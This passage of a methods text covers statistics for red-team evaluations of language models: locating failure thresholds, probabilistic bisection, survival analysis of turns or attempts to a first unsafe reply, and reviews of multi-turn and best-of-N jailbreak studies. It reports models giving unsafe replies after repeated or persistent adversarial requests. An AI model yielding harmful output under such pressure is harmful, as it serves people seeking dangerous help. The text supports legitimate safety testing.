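The hinge just described shows how this would work if the team could see the exact log-odds and weighted all levels equally. If the first guess is level 5, the lines fitted to levels 1 to 5 and levels 6 to 8 cross at 4.5. With 4.5 as the new guess, the lines fitted to levels 1 to 4 and levels 5 to 8 cross at 4, the true breakpoint, and the estimate stays at 4 in the next round.

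The same regression gives an approximate standard error for the breakpoint, the standard error of $\gamma$ divided by the absolute value of $\kappa$. The location of a slight bend is therefore very uncertain. With yes-or-no results from a few doses, the method may also fail to converge or stop at a poor local solution. If one side has no failures, its log-odds have no finite estimate. The profile likelihood for a jump avoids this problem because the team can calculate it directly from the failure rates on each side. The R package *segmented* fits both bends and jumps.

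### Forty trials with an apparent jump

Suppose the red team gets ten more trials than usual and runs five at each of the ladder's eight levels. The failure counts, invented like the rest of the example, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4 from the lowest level to the highest. The failure rate seems to jump from 20% at level 5 to 60% at level 6.

A jump after level 5 puts 2 failures in 25 trials on one side and 11 in 15 on the other. The best-fitting rates are 8% and 73%, and the log-likelihood is

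$$2\ln 0.08 + 23\ln 0.92 + 11\ln 0.733 + 4\ln 0.267 = -15.7$$

| Jump after level | Failures up to that level | Failures above it | Log-likelihood | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 13 of 35 | −23.1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 13 of 30 | −20.5 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 25 | −17.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 | −17.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 of 25 | 11 of 15 | −15.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 of 30 | 8 of 10 | −18.5 | 2.9 |
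| 7 | 9 of 35 | 4 of 5 | −22.5 | 6.8 |

The usual 95% interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 units of the best. By that limit, the jump could come after level 3, 4 or 5. This interval is probably too narrow, because the 1.92 limit assumes that the log-likelihood varies smoothly with the parameter, and here it moves in steps. In 2000, the economist Bruce Hansen worked out a limit for regressions with a jump. In large samples, and for a jump that is small relative to the noise, it is 3.68 units. By this limit, the jump could also come after level 6.

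All of this assumes there is a jump. The smooth curve from the constructed example has a log-likelihood of −14.4 without any parameters fitted to these results. This is better than the best jump model, even though that model's position and two rates were fitted. A logistic curve fitted to the results reaches −14.2. The 40 trials therefore give no grounds for claiming a jump, despite the striking rise from 20% to 60%.

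A hinge would not help either. A model with a separate failure rate for each level has a log-likelihood of −13.4, the highest that any model of these levels can reach. Adding a bend or jump to the fitted logistic curve could therefore raise its log-likelihood by at most about 0.9, which would be unremarkable for one extra parameter, let alone two.

More trials would separate the two explanations, but slowly. If the smooth curve is true, one more trial at every level increases its average lead over the best jump by about 0.40 units. A lead of 3 units, or a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, takes about 60 trials in total, and probably somewhat more because the jump model can fit chance patterns.

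### Why ordinary tests for a breakpoint fail

An analyst might compare the best jump with a constant failure rate. In the 40 trials the constant rate has a log-likelihood of −25.2, so the jump is ahead by 9.6 units. This is strong evidence that failures rise with dose, but any steep enough rise would produce it. The useful comparison is with a smooth curve, and the simplest way to make it is to add a jump to the logistic line:

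$$\ell(d) = \alpha + \beta d + \delta\,\mathbf{1}(d>\tau)$$

The question is then whether $\delta$ differs from zero. The standard likelihood-ratio test doubles the gain in log-likelihood and compares it with 3.84, the 5% limit for one extra parameter. That limit is wrong here because the theory behind the test requires each parameter to have a definite true value, and the breakpoint $\tau$ has none if $\delta$ is zero, since every $\tau$ then fits equally well. Robert Davies gave the standard treatment of this problem in 1987.

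Searching several places for the largest gain in fit, then testing it as though it were the only one considered, detects too many false jumps. If the true failure rate is constant and eight levels have equal numbers of trials, there are seven possible places for a jump, and the largest statistic exceeds the usual 5% limit of 3.84 about 20% of the time in large samples. The correct limit is close to 6.8. A finer ladder has more places to search, which raises the limit further.

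Davies derived an upper bound on the p-value that allows for the search. For threshold regression, Hansen simulated the distribution of the largest statistic. A red team can similarly fit the smooth curve, generate a thousand artificial sets of results from it, and search each set for its best jump. If adding a jump improves the fit to many of the artificial sets at least as much as it improves the fit to the real results, the real jump is probably due to chance. Simulation also handles small numbers of yes-or-no results better than a large-sample formula does.

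### Zooming in on a true jump

When there is a jump, adaptive sampling can locate it far more efficiently than it can locate a point on a smooth curve. Lan, Banerjee and Michailidis (2009), in *Change-point estimation under adaptive sampling*, studied a two-stage method. The experimenter spreads half the measurements over the whole range, estimates where the jump is, and takes the other half in a narrow interval around the estimate.

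Without noise, thirty evenly spaced doses locate the jump to within about a thirtieth of the range. A two-stage design that spaces fifteen doses evenly, then places fifteen more within the two gaps around the jump, locates it to within less than a hundredth. In large samples, the error of the one-stage estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the two-stage error shrinks almost in proportion to $1/n^2$. Lan and colleagues also show that dividing the sample equally between the stages is best.

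Lan and colleagues tried two-stage sampling on a simulated queueing system in which average delay jumps when the load reaches about 0.8. Each measurement was an average over 500,000 customers. With 70 measurements, one-stage sampling put the jump at 0.737, with a 95% interval from 0.682 to 0.793, which excludes 0.8. The two-stage estimate was 0.796, with an interval from 0.781 to 0.811. Spacing the first-stage loads evenly instead of drawing them at random gave 0.802, and they recommend even spacing when the budget is small.

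A red-team trial is much noisier than an average over half a million customers. How precisely the jump can be located depends on its height divided by the standard deviation of a single measurement. This ratio is about 4 for a jump in failure rate from 5% to 95%, and 1.5 for one from 20% to 80%. In simulations with 50 measurements, the 95% interval covered 4% of the dose range when the ratio was 5, but 28%, or about two levels of the eight-level ladder, when it was 2.

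The second stage also depends on the first finding roughly the right place. *M-estimation in multistage sampling procedures* (2014) points out that if the narrow interval misses the jump, every new measurement comes from a flat stretch and doesn't help locate it. Lan and colleagues excluded a few extreme results, mostly from such misses, from their efficiency comparisons. When they included these results for a three-stage version, the improvement over one-stage sampling became small.

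Their rule of thumb is 35 to 50 measurements per stage, so a budget of 30 doesn't cover even one stage. A team that wants to zoom anyway should keep the second interval wide and treat a run of identical results as a warning that the interval may have missed the jump. The team also needs a dose it can vary finely, such as context length, because with fixed categories there is nothing to test between level 5 and level 6.

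### Bisection when answers can be wrong

Ordinary bisection permanently discards half of the remaining range after each result, so one misleading result can rule out the correct dose. Waeber, Frazier and Henderson conclude in *Probabilistic Bisection Search for Stochastic Root Finding* that under noise this method "will fail almost surely".

Suppose a search on the constructed curve tests level 4 first, moves lower after a failure and higher after a safe run, and continues until one level is left. It returns the correct level, 5, only when level 4 gives a safe run and levels 6 and 5 both give failures, which has a probability of $0.845 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or 13%. It returns level 7 or 8 in 42% of searches.

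A true jump is easier to locate. If the failure rate jumps from 20% to 80%, each trial points in the right direction 80% of the time. A binary search over eight levels needs three correct answers in a row, which has a probability of 51% with one trial per query. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) describes the obvious remedy of repeating each query and taking the majority answer. With nine trials per query, the search uses 27 trials and is right 94% of the time. But it runs all nine trials at a level even when the first few agree.

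In 1963 Michael Horstein devised probabilistic bisection, which uses trials more efficiently. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) recounts that he was working on how to send a number over a noisy channel when the sender can see which bits arrived. His method keeps a probability for every possible position of the jump, tests at the median of that distribution, and updates the probabilities instead of discarding half of the range.

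Suppose the first level with an 80% failure rate is equally likely to be any of the eight. Half of the probability is at levels 1 to 4, so the team tests level 4, and the run is safe. A safe run has a probability of 0.2 if the jump to 80% comes at or before level 4 and 0.8 if it comes later. The update multiplies the probabilities of levels 1 to 4 by 0.4 and those of levels 5 to 8 by 1.6, which keeps the total at 1.

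| First high-failure level | At the start | After a safe run at level 4 | After a failure at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of levels 1 to 4 | 12.5% | 5% | 7% |
| Levels 5 and 6, each | 12.5% | 20% | 29% |
| Levels 7 and 8, each | 12.5% | 20% | 7% |

After the safe run, levels 5 and 6 are equally close to the median, and the team chooses to test level 6. The test produces a failure, which makes levels 5 and 6 more likely but leaves 29% of the probability at levels 1 to 4, because the first result may have been misleading. The team tests level 5 next.

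Waeber and colleagues proved in 2013 that the average error shrinks exponentially with the number of trials when the chance of a correct answer is constant and known and the team always tests at the median. They mention a function with a sudden jump as one case where a constant, known chance is realistic. If the failure rates on the two sides of the jump do not add up to 100%, as with 8% and 73%, a failure and a safe run provide different amounts of evidence, and the update should use the actual probabilities.

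A related problem is even closer to a red team's task. *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals* describes work by Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg on finding the last coin whose chance of landing heads is below a chosen target, in a row of biased coins ordered by that chance. If each coin is a dose and heads is a failure, this is a search for the last dose below the 30% threshold.

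### Why the gains vanish on a smooth curve

With a jump, a trial at the exact median yields the same amount of information however far the search has narrowed. In the 20%-to-80% case, that amount is 0.28 bits. With a smooth curve, each trial yields less as the search narrows. In the constructed example, the yield falls from 0.37 bits with eight candidate midpoints to 0.08 with three.

The number of trials needed at one dose shows the same effect. Suppose the team is looking for the dose with a 50% failure rate, which is level 6, and wants enough trials at a nearby dose for the expected failure rate there to differ from 50% by about two standard errors. This takes 24 trials one level away, 88 half a level away, and more than 2,100 a tenth of a level away.

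*Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) adapts the method to this situation. It repeats trials at one dose until the running difference between the counts of the two answers is large enough to show the direction reliably, and only then updates the probabilities. The error still shrinks exponentially with the number of doses tested. But the number of trials per dose grows without limit near the target, so the error shrinks slightly more slowly in total trials $T$ than $1/\sqrt{T}$, the ordinary rate for estimating a point on a smooth curve.

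The repeated test also uses many queries from the start. With the paper's stopping rule and a required reliability of 90%, the search needs at least eight trials at a dose before it can move, even if they all give the same result. A budget of 30 trials would therefore cover at most three doses. Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017), in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, instead estimate the chance of a correct answer at each location from batches of repeated queries. They found that performance varied considerably with the rule for choosing the next location, and that picking a random quantile of the current distribution worked well.

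For a red team with 30 trials, probabilistic bisection makes sense if the team has a specific reason to expect a jump, such as a known context limit. Otherwise psi-marginal, the grid method that targets the threshold directly, is safer. If its grid includes steep slopes, it can also take advantage of an abrupt change without assuming one.

### Answer collapse in GPT-4o mini

Kutomanov's study of instruction load contains the most detailed published data on a failure of this kind. GPT-4o mini had to copy a meaningless text of 20 to 10,240 words, ten words per line, while applying word-replacement rules. Besides wrong replacements, the study recorded requests in which the model "lost the text", meaning that it stopped before the end or skipped, merged or added lines so that later lines were out of place. The model lost the text in 995 of 2,958 requests (33.6%). That percentage reflects the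 mix of loads in the experiment and is not the failure rate at any one load.

The fitted formula for the probability $p$ of losing the text is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -20.00 + 2.40\log_2\frac{v}{20} + 12.25\,s^{0.71}$$

where $v$ is the length of the text in words and $s$ is the share of its distinct words that the rules replace. Each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of collapse by $e^{2.40}$, or about 11. If the model had the same small chance of losing its place on every line, the odds would only about double. The risk per line therefore grows, and a separate analysis of where the collapses began suggests that it grows as the answer proceeds.

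Before choosing this formula, Kutomanov estimated a separate effect for each doubling of length. The effects increased roughly in a straight line, whereas a single jump would have produced two plateaus. The data therefore support a steep but smooth rise. They don't show whether individual texts have their own sharp limits, because pooling the texts would blur those limits.

A red team with few trials could easily mistake this gradual rise for a jump. If the rules replace a quarter of the distinct words, the formula gives collapse rates of 1% at 500 words, 13% at 1,000, 63% at 2,000 and 95% at 4,000. The rate climbs from 10% to 90% as length increases 3.6-fold, from about 910 to 3,240 words. But five trials at each of the four lengths might produce 0, 1, 3 and 5 failures, which looks like a jump between 1,000 and 2,000 words.

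The accuracy of single replacements follows a bent line more closely. At the start of an answer, accuracy was about the same for all texts up to roughly 270 words, after which the log-odds of a correct replacement fell by 1.60 with each doubling of length. The 95% interval for the bend runs from 146 to 517 words. Kutomanov fitted a rounded version of the hinge, which replaces $(d-\tau)_+$ with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(d-\tau) + \sqrt{(d-\tau)^2+\omega^2}\right]$$

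where $d$ is the logarithm of the length and $\omega$ is the width of the transition. A width of zero gives back the sharp hinge. The estimate for text length did converge to zero, but Kutomanov says that the data do not determine the width and that the bend is not a sharp threshold established by measurement. For the position of a word within the answer, the data did determine the width, at 2.23 doublings, so that bend is clearly gradual.

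Other models may behave differently. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, and Kutomanov warns against assuming that its patterns are universal. IFScale, an earlier benchmark that he reviews, tested 20 models on up to 500 instructions. IFScale describes the decline as linear for some models and exponential for others, and reports that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a critical number of instructions, then deteriorated quickly. These descriptions do not include an estimated breakpoint or interval.

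### What creates false breakpoints

Unevenly spaced test levels can make a straight line look as if it has a breakpoint. Suppose the log-odds of failure rise by 1 with each doubling of context, and the levels are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The log-odds rise by only 0.42 from level 3 to level 4, then by 1 per level. A hinge fitted to the level numbers will show a breakpoint at level 4 that comes entirely from the spacing. The team should fit the curve to the measured dose, on a scale chosen in advance.

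A second factor that changes along with the dose can also suggest a false threshold. In Kutomanov's data, all nine requests with 256 rules lost the text, but requests with more rules also had longer texts. At a given length and share of replaced words, the number of rules made no difference to the collapse rate, so the nine failures don't show a limit on the number of rules.

Technical limits produce real jumps unrelated to safety behaviour. GPT-4o mini can write at most 16,384 tokens, and a longer correct answer would look like a collapse, so Kutomanov excluded tasks that required one. A judge that reads only the first part of a long transcript would cause the opposite error, because it would count later failures as safe. A change in the provider's filters halfway through a rising series of doses also looks like a breakpoint.

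All-or-nothing scoring makes a mild decline look steep. In one study that Kutomanov reviews, GPT-4o met 94% of requirements when given one at a time and 85% when given ten at once, but the share of answers that met every requirement fell from 94% to 21%. A red team that counts a long task as a failure if any step goes wrong will see the same exaggeration, so it should also record the result of each step.

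The choice of analysis method can greatly affect the estimated location of a change. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small language model and looked for the point in training at which it began to treat grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differently. They applied two change-point methods to the same training run. For one type of determiner-noun agreement, the first method put the change at update 20,000 and the second at update 6,850. Across nine types of sentence that the model learned late, the averages were 20,367 and 6,994.

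The first method picks the point with the largest difference between the average before it and the average after it. It does not adjust for the number of measurements in each average, and averages of fewer measurements vary more. This favours points near the ends of the series, and several of its estimates are at update 350 or beyond update 28,000 in a run of 30,800. The second method looks for any change in the distribution, including its spread, so the two methods also detect slightly different kinds of change.

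A breakpoint that passes these checks may still be a steep, smooth rise between two neighbouring levels. To distinguish a jump from a smooth rise, the team needs trials at doses between those levels, preferably with a single prompt. If the failure rate halfway between levels 5 and 6 matches the rate at one of them, the team has narrowed the possible jump to half a level. An intermediate rate is evidence for a gradual change, but five trials at that dose would rarely be enough to show whether the change is gradual or a jump.

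## Thresholds counted in turns or attempts

The designs so far choose a dose and then run one trial at it. This doesn't suit a dose that builds up within a run, such as the number of turns or attempts. A conversation that reaches its eighth turn has already passed through the first seven, and a tester who repeats a request 14 times has also tested every smaller number of attempts. Because one run tests every dose up to the point where it stops, the team chooses how many runs to start and how long to let each one continue, rather than which dose to test next.

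Each run yields a time to first failure, counted in turns or attempts, unless it ends before the model fails. If a run stops after eight safe turns, we know only that the first failure would have come after turn 8. Statisticians call such a result censored and handle it with survival analysis, a set of methods that comes from studies of how long patients live and machines last.

### Hazard, survival and median

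Let $T$ be the turn of the first failure. The survival curve $S(t)$ is the probability that a run gets through turn $t$ without failing. The hazard $h(t)$ is the probability of a first failure at turn $t$ among runs that were safe until then:

$$S(t) = P(T > t), \qquad h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t), \qquad S(t) = \prod_{s \le t}\bigl(1-h(s)\bigr)$$

The median time to failure is the first turn by which at least half of the runs have failed. The failure threshold is defined the same way, but with the target rate in place of one half.

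Suppose the eight doses in the constructed example are conversation turns, and the failure curve gives the probability that a run has failed by each turn.

| Turn | Failed by this turn | Survival | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 96.7% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 92.7% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 84.5% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 30% | 70% | 17.2% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 28.6% |
| 7 | 70% | 30% | 40.0% |
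| 8 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 48.3% |

The 30% threshold is turn 5 and the median is turn 6. Although the hazard can rise or fall from one turn to the next, the share of runs that have failed can never fall, so the team doesn't need to check that this curve is monotonic.

A run that continues until it fails or reaches turn 8 reveals its outcome at all eight doses. Thirty such runs would therefore reach the 75% accuracy that was only a theoretical limit for the cancer designs. These runs would take about 6.2 turns each, or 187 turns in all.

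### A small Kaplan–Meier table

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958, estimates the survival curve when some runs are censored. For each turn, it calculates what share of the runs still going get through without failing, then multiplies these shares together. The ten runs below are invented. Five failed, at turns 3, 5, 5, 6 and 8. One run lost its connection after turn 4, another after turn 6, and three reached the limit of eight turns.

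| Turn | Runs still going | First failures | Stopped without failure | Share passing safely | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/10 | 100% |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9/9 | 90% |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6/8 | 67.5% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 56.3% |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4/4 | 56.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3/4 | 42.2% |

An estimated 32.5% of runs have failed by turn 5, so the estimated threshold is turn 5. The estimated median is turn 8, two turns later than the true median. With only ten runs, the estimates are imprecise, and the standard error of the 32.5% figure is 15.5 percentage points by Greenwood's formula, the usual method.

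Leaving out the censored runs would give a median of 5, the middle of the five failure times. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, appears to make this mistake. He sent 60 harmful prompts to three small models, up to ten times each, and reports a median of two attempts for Llama 3.2 3B. But 90% of the prompts had not produced a failure after ten attempts, so the true median must be above ten. He also reports a median of two for Phi-3 Mini, where 57% of prompts had not produced a failure after five attempts and 48% had not after ten, which puts the median between six and ten.

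If fewer than half of the runs fail, the median number of turns to failure can't be calculated. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) use a measure that can always be calculated, the sum of the shares of runs that have failed by each step, up to the limit. For the ten runs above, the sum over eight turns is 2.0. Earlier failures make the sum larger, so it can distinguish two models with the same final failure rate. They also compare hazards between languages within each harmful scenario, so that differences in scenario difficulty don't distort the comparison. They found that agents were not consistently easier to misuse in languages with fewer online resources.

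Kaplan–Meier assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how close the run was to failing. This is usually true when a connection is lost, but not when a tester abandons conversations after firm refusals. In that case the remaining runs are more likely to fail, so the estimated threshold is too low.

Judge errors also accumulate over a run. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, a model that never fails will appear to have failed within ten turns in 18% of runs and within 50 turns in 64%. A person should read the response that ended each run. If it was safe, the run can continue.

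### Conversations of up to 51 replies

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports the longest published conversations of this kind. Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models on two harmful prompts, one seeking specialist medical advice and the other about weapons. A second copy of each model played a persistent user, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply.

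Their "depth" counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. Up to depth 11, they generated two versions of every message, producing a tree of 2,048 conversations, and repeated this with ten random seeds. For the long conversations, they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
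|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The paper also plots one tree for Llama 3.2 3B on the medical prompt, where the share of safe replies falls from nearly 100% to about 45% at depth 11. This result comes from a single seed on one of the three models.

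Salmani and Lewis kept each conversation going after its first failure, so a model could fail at the third reply and be safe at the sixth. These percentages are therefore not a survival curve, but they do give an upper limit on survival, because a conversation with no failures through the sixth reply must have a safe sixth reply. On the medical prompt, at most 38% to 46% of conversations survived that long, depending on the model, so the median time to first failure is at most six replies for all three models.

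In the tree experiment, each first-reply figure is based on only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees. Even 20 safe replies out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The 2,048 replies at depth 11 of a tree share much of their earlier conversation, so they provide far less information than 2,048 separate runs.

The cause of the decline is uncertain. The classifier rated the simulated user's messages as increasingly safe over time, which suggests that more openly harmful requests did not cause it. But a mild follow-up can still pursue a harmful aim, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge. Conversation length, the user's earlier messages and the model's earlier concessions changed together. A similar decline would also appear if the classifier made more errors in longer conversations.

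### Why failed runs are short

If a run stops at its first failure, its length depends on the result. In the ten invented runs, four of the six that ended before turn 8 had failed, compared with one of the four that reached turn 8. A plot of failure rate against final length would make longer conversations look safer, even though the hazard in the underlying example rises at every turn.

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) show how strong this effect can be in *PSYCHOPASS*. They generated 7,525 adversarial conversations of up to eight turns and trained classifiers to distinguish conversations where the model failed from those where it stayed safe. The classifiers used the path each conversation traced through a numerical representation of its text. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random conversation with a failure above a random safe one, was 0.991, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

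Almost all of that accuracy came from conversation length. Conversations with a failure ended after 3.3 turns on average, while the safe ones used all eight. Removing the number of turns from the data made no difference, because it could still be inferred from the total length of the path. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of 2,926 conversations, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

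Comparing total tokens, cost or number of refusals between failed and safe runs makes the same mistake. The fair comparison is between runs that have reached the same turn, which are also the runs over which the hazard is defined.

### More runs or longer runs

If the total number of turns is fixed, a lower limit on turns per run allows more runs but provides no data on turns past the limit. The options below are for the constructed example, with a total of 120 turns.

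| Limit per run | Average turns used | Runs | Standard error of the failure rate at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 turns | 3.9 | 31 | cannot be estimated |
| 5 turns | 4.7 | 25 | 9.2 points |
| 6 turns | 5.4 | 22 | 9.8 points |
| 8 turns | 6.2 | 19 | 10.5 points |

Raising the limit from five turns to eight increases the standard error at turn 5 by only about a seventh, since many runs fail before they use the extra turns. It also lets the team find a threshold as late as turn 8. If the model fails fairly often, a limit slightly beyond the latest plausible threshold therefore protects against missing a late threshold with little loss of precision.

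Giving every run a long limit uses many turns if the model rarely fails. At a constant hazard of 1% per turn, a run with a limit of 50 turns uses 39.5 on average, so 120 turns would cover about three runs. The team could instead give most runs a short limit and a few a long one, as long as it assigns the limits at random before the runs start. It can then apply the usual Kaplan–Meier estimator to both groups together.

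Short runs can replace long ones only if the hazard is constant. The precision of the estimated hazard then depends on the number of failures observed, and ten failures give a relative standard error of roughly 32% however the team divides its turns among runs. But a team that wrongly assumes a constant hazard can make large errors. In the constructed example, the hazard at turn 3 is 4.1%. If it stayed at that level, 25% of runs would have failed by turn 8, but the true share is 84.5%.

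### Guaranteed lower bounds on time to failure

A developer may want to say, with a known chance of being right, that a prompt will produce at least 40 safe responses before an unsafe one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) provides such bounds for new prompts. With the usual setting, the bounds should hold for 90% of those prompts.

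The method starts with a statistical model that predicts each prompt's time to failure from its text. To correct the predictions, it takes a separate set of prompts and randomly either runs each one up to a predicted length or skips it, with a probability fixed in advance. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of being run counts four times, to represent similar prompts that were skipped. The method then sets the lower bounds on time to failure as high as possible while keeping the weighted share of prompts that fail before their bound at or below 10%.

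The probabilities are chosen to keep the average weight as small as the budget allows. If $\ell_i$ is the planned number of attempts for prompt $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the probability of running it, they minimise $\sum 1/\pi_i$ while keeping the expected number of planned attempts, $\sum \ell_i\pi_i$, within the budget. As long as no probability reaches 1, the solution makes $\pi_i$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{\ell_i}$, so a prompt with four times as many planned attempts is half as likely to be run.

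Davidov and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B with 99,442 sentence openings. They generated about 30 million responses and used an automatic classifier to detect toxic ones. The bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget, while uncorrected predictions were too cautious. Larger budgets gave higher, more useful bounds.

The formal guarantee needs many prompts. With $n$ calibration prompts and a largest weight of $\gamma$, the guaranteed coverage is 90% minus

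$$\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the calibration data are unrepresentative. Even with the smallest possible weight, 1, and a $\delta$ of 5%, the deduction is 3 points for 20,000 prompts but 84 points for 30. A red team with 30 runs would get a guarantee of about 6%, which is useless. The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so it need not hold for a group picked out because its bounds are high.

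Fixing each limit before the run wastes attempts, because the responses may soon show whether a prompt is worth pursuing. But if the limit depends on the responses, it is no longer independent of the time to failure, and this proof fails. DAPRO, which Feldman and Romano introduced in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (May 2026), allocates turns as results arrive and still gives a guaranteed lower bound on time to failure.

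Stopping decisions can depend on earlier responses without biasing the estimate if the team randomizes each decision with known probabilities and weights the conversations to match. Suppose a team always continues after a wavering response but continues only half the time, at random, after a firm refusal. A conversation that continues after two firm refusals then counts four times, for itself and for the three similar ones that, on average, were stopped. This weighting increases variance, since a few heavily weighted runs can dominate a small sample.

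*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026), a follow-up, handles tasks that arrive one after another, updating its upper bounds on the time an agent needs to succeed after each task. In one test with 1,000 retrieval tasks and an average budget of 25 steps per task, the bounds held at close to the intended 90% rate and were much tighter than those of a simpler corrected method. Lotan and colleagues suggest using the approach for unsafe events too, but a safety claim would need a lower bound, because an upper bound only gives a time by which failure is likely.

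### From few attempts to many

Repeated attempts differ from turns because each attempt starts over. If a prompt fails with probability $\theta$ per attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails at least once in $N$ attempts with probability $1-(1-\theta)^N$. If every prompt fails 5% of the time, 14 attempts per prompt produce at least one failure for 51% of prompts, and 100 attempts do so for over 99%.

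The same 5% average could also arise if half the prompts fail 10% of the time and the other half never fail. Fourteen attempts then produce a failure for only 39% of prompts, and the curve levels off at 50%.

In the mixture, the pooled hazard falls from 5% at the first attempt to 2% at the 14th, although no prompt's failure rate changes, because the vulnerable prompts fail early and leave the resistant ones. A similar mixture is enough to explain why Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell over ten attempts. Each attempt began a new conversation, so the model had no memory of earlier attempts, and the fall doesn't require the critical window that Topol suggests, in which safeguards weaken.

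Repetition can also explain results that look like adaptation. *Adaptive Adversaries* reports attack success of 0% to 1% on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacking model had 15 rounds to adjust its approach. The defending models kept no memory between rounds, so each round was a separate attempt rather than another turn in a continuing conversation. Even without adaptation, 15 independent attempts with a 1% success rate would produce at least one success 14% of the time.

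SABER, an estimator by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predicts the result of many attempts from a few. It assumes that failure rates vary across prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$. Averaging $(1-\theta)^N$ over that distribution gives the share of prompts that survive $N$ attempts:

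$$S(N) = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The team runs every prompt $n$ times, fits $a$ and $b$ to the failure counts, and scales up the observed survival:

$$S(N) \approx S(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

If 40% of prompts survive 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4, then about 16% should survive 1,000. When $a$ is small, many prompts have failure rates near zero, so survival declines slowly.

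Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 prompts, with two models, three attack methods and two judges. It used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the share of prompts that would fail within 1,000 attempts, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points and a maximum error of 6 points. A simpler method, which treats each prompt's observed failure rate as its true rate, had a mean error of 12.04 points because it assigns a rate of zero to any prompt without an observed failure. A prompt that fails 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of showing no failure in 100 attempts, yet it will almost certainly fail within 1,000.

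With 40 prompts instead of 159, SABER's mean error was still only 2.9 points. But 100 attempts on each of 159 prompts is 15,900 trials, and even its smallest tests, with ten attempts per prompt, used 1,590. The method suits studies that can run many trials and score them automatically, rather than those limited to 30.

SABER also can't represent a plateau, because its formula always approaches 100% failure. In the mixture above, half the prompts have failed after 100 attempts and no more ever will. Fitting SABER to a large sample of such data gives an $a$ of about 0.3 and a prediction of 75% failure by 1,000 attempts, when the true figure is 50%. A team can check for this by comparing the formula with the observed curve at smaller numbers of attempts. Here the formula predicts that survival falls by about a fifth between 50 and 100 attempts, but the observed curve is almost flat.

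A flat curve doesn't prove that the remaining prompts are safe. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 90% chance of showing no failure in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000. A late change in the curve's shape could also come from the finite size of the prompt set, because a few prompts that rarely fail eventually determine that shape. The team should therefore report the failure rate at the largest number of attempts it ran, and label anything beyond that as a prediction that depends on the assumed mixture.

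## Rehearsing the design, stopping and stating what was shown

Simulated trials take very little compute, so a team can find many of a design's faults before it queries the model. The team writes down several plausible failure curves, runs the design thousands of times on each with random outcomes, and compares the estimated thresholds with that curve's true threshold. The results help the team choose a prior, a stopping rule and the number of trials to hold in reserve.

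### Six curves for a rehearsal

Wheeler and colleagues recommend simulating a cancer trial on one curve for each dose that could be the right answer, one whose threshold is below the lowest dose, one whose threshold is above the highest, and some unlikely extremes. *A nonparametric Bayesian continual reassessment method in single-agent dose-finding studies* used six curves with eight doses and a 30% target, the same set-up as the constructed example. One rose steadily, one jumped to 60% just above the correct dose, two were nearly flat, and two already had too many failures at the lowest doses. None fell as the dose rose, so a red team should add one that falls.

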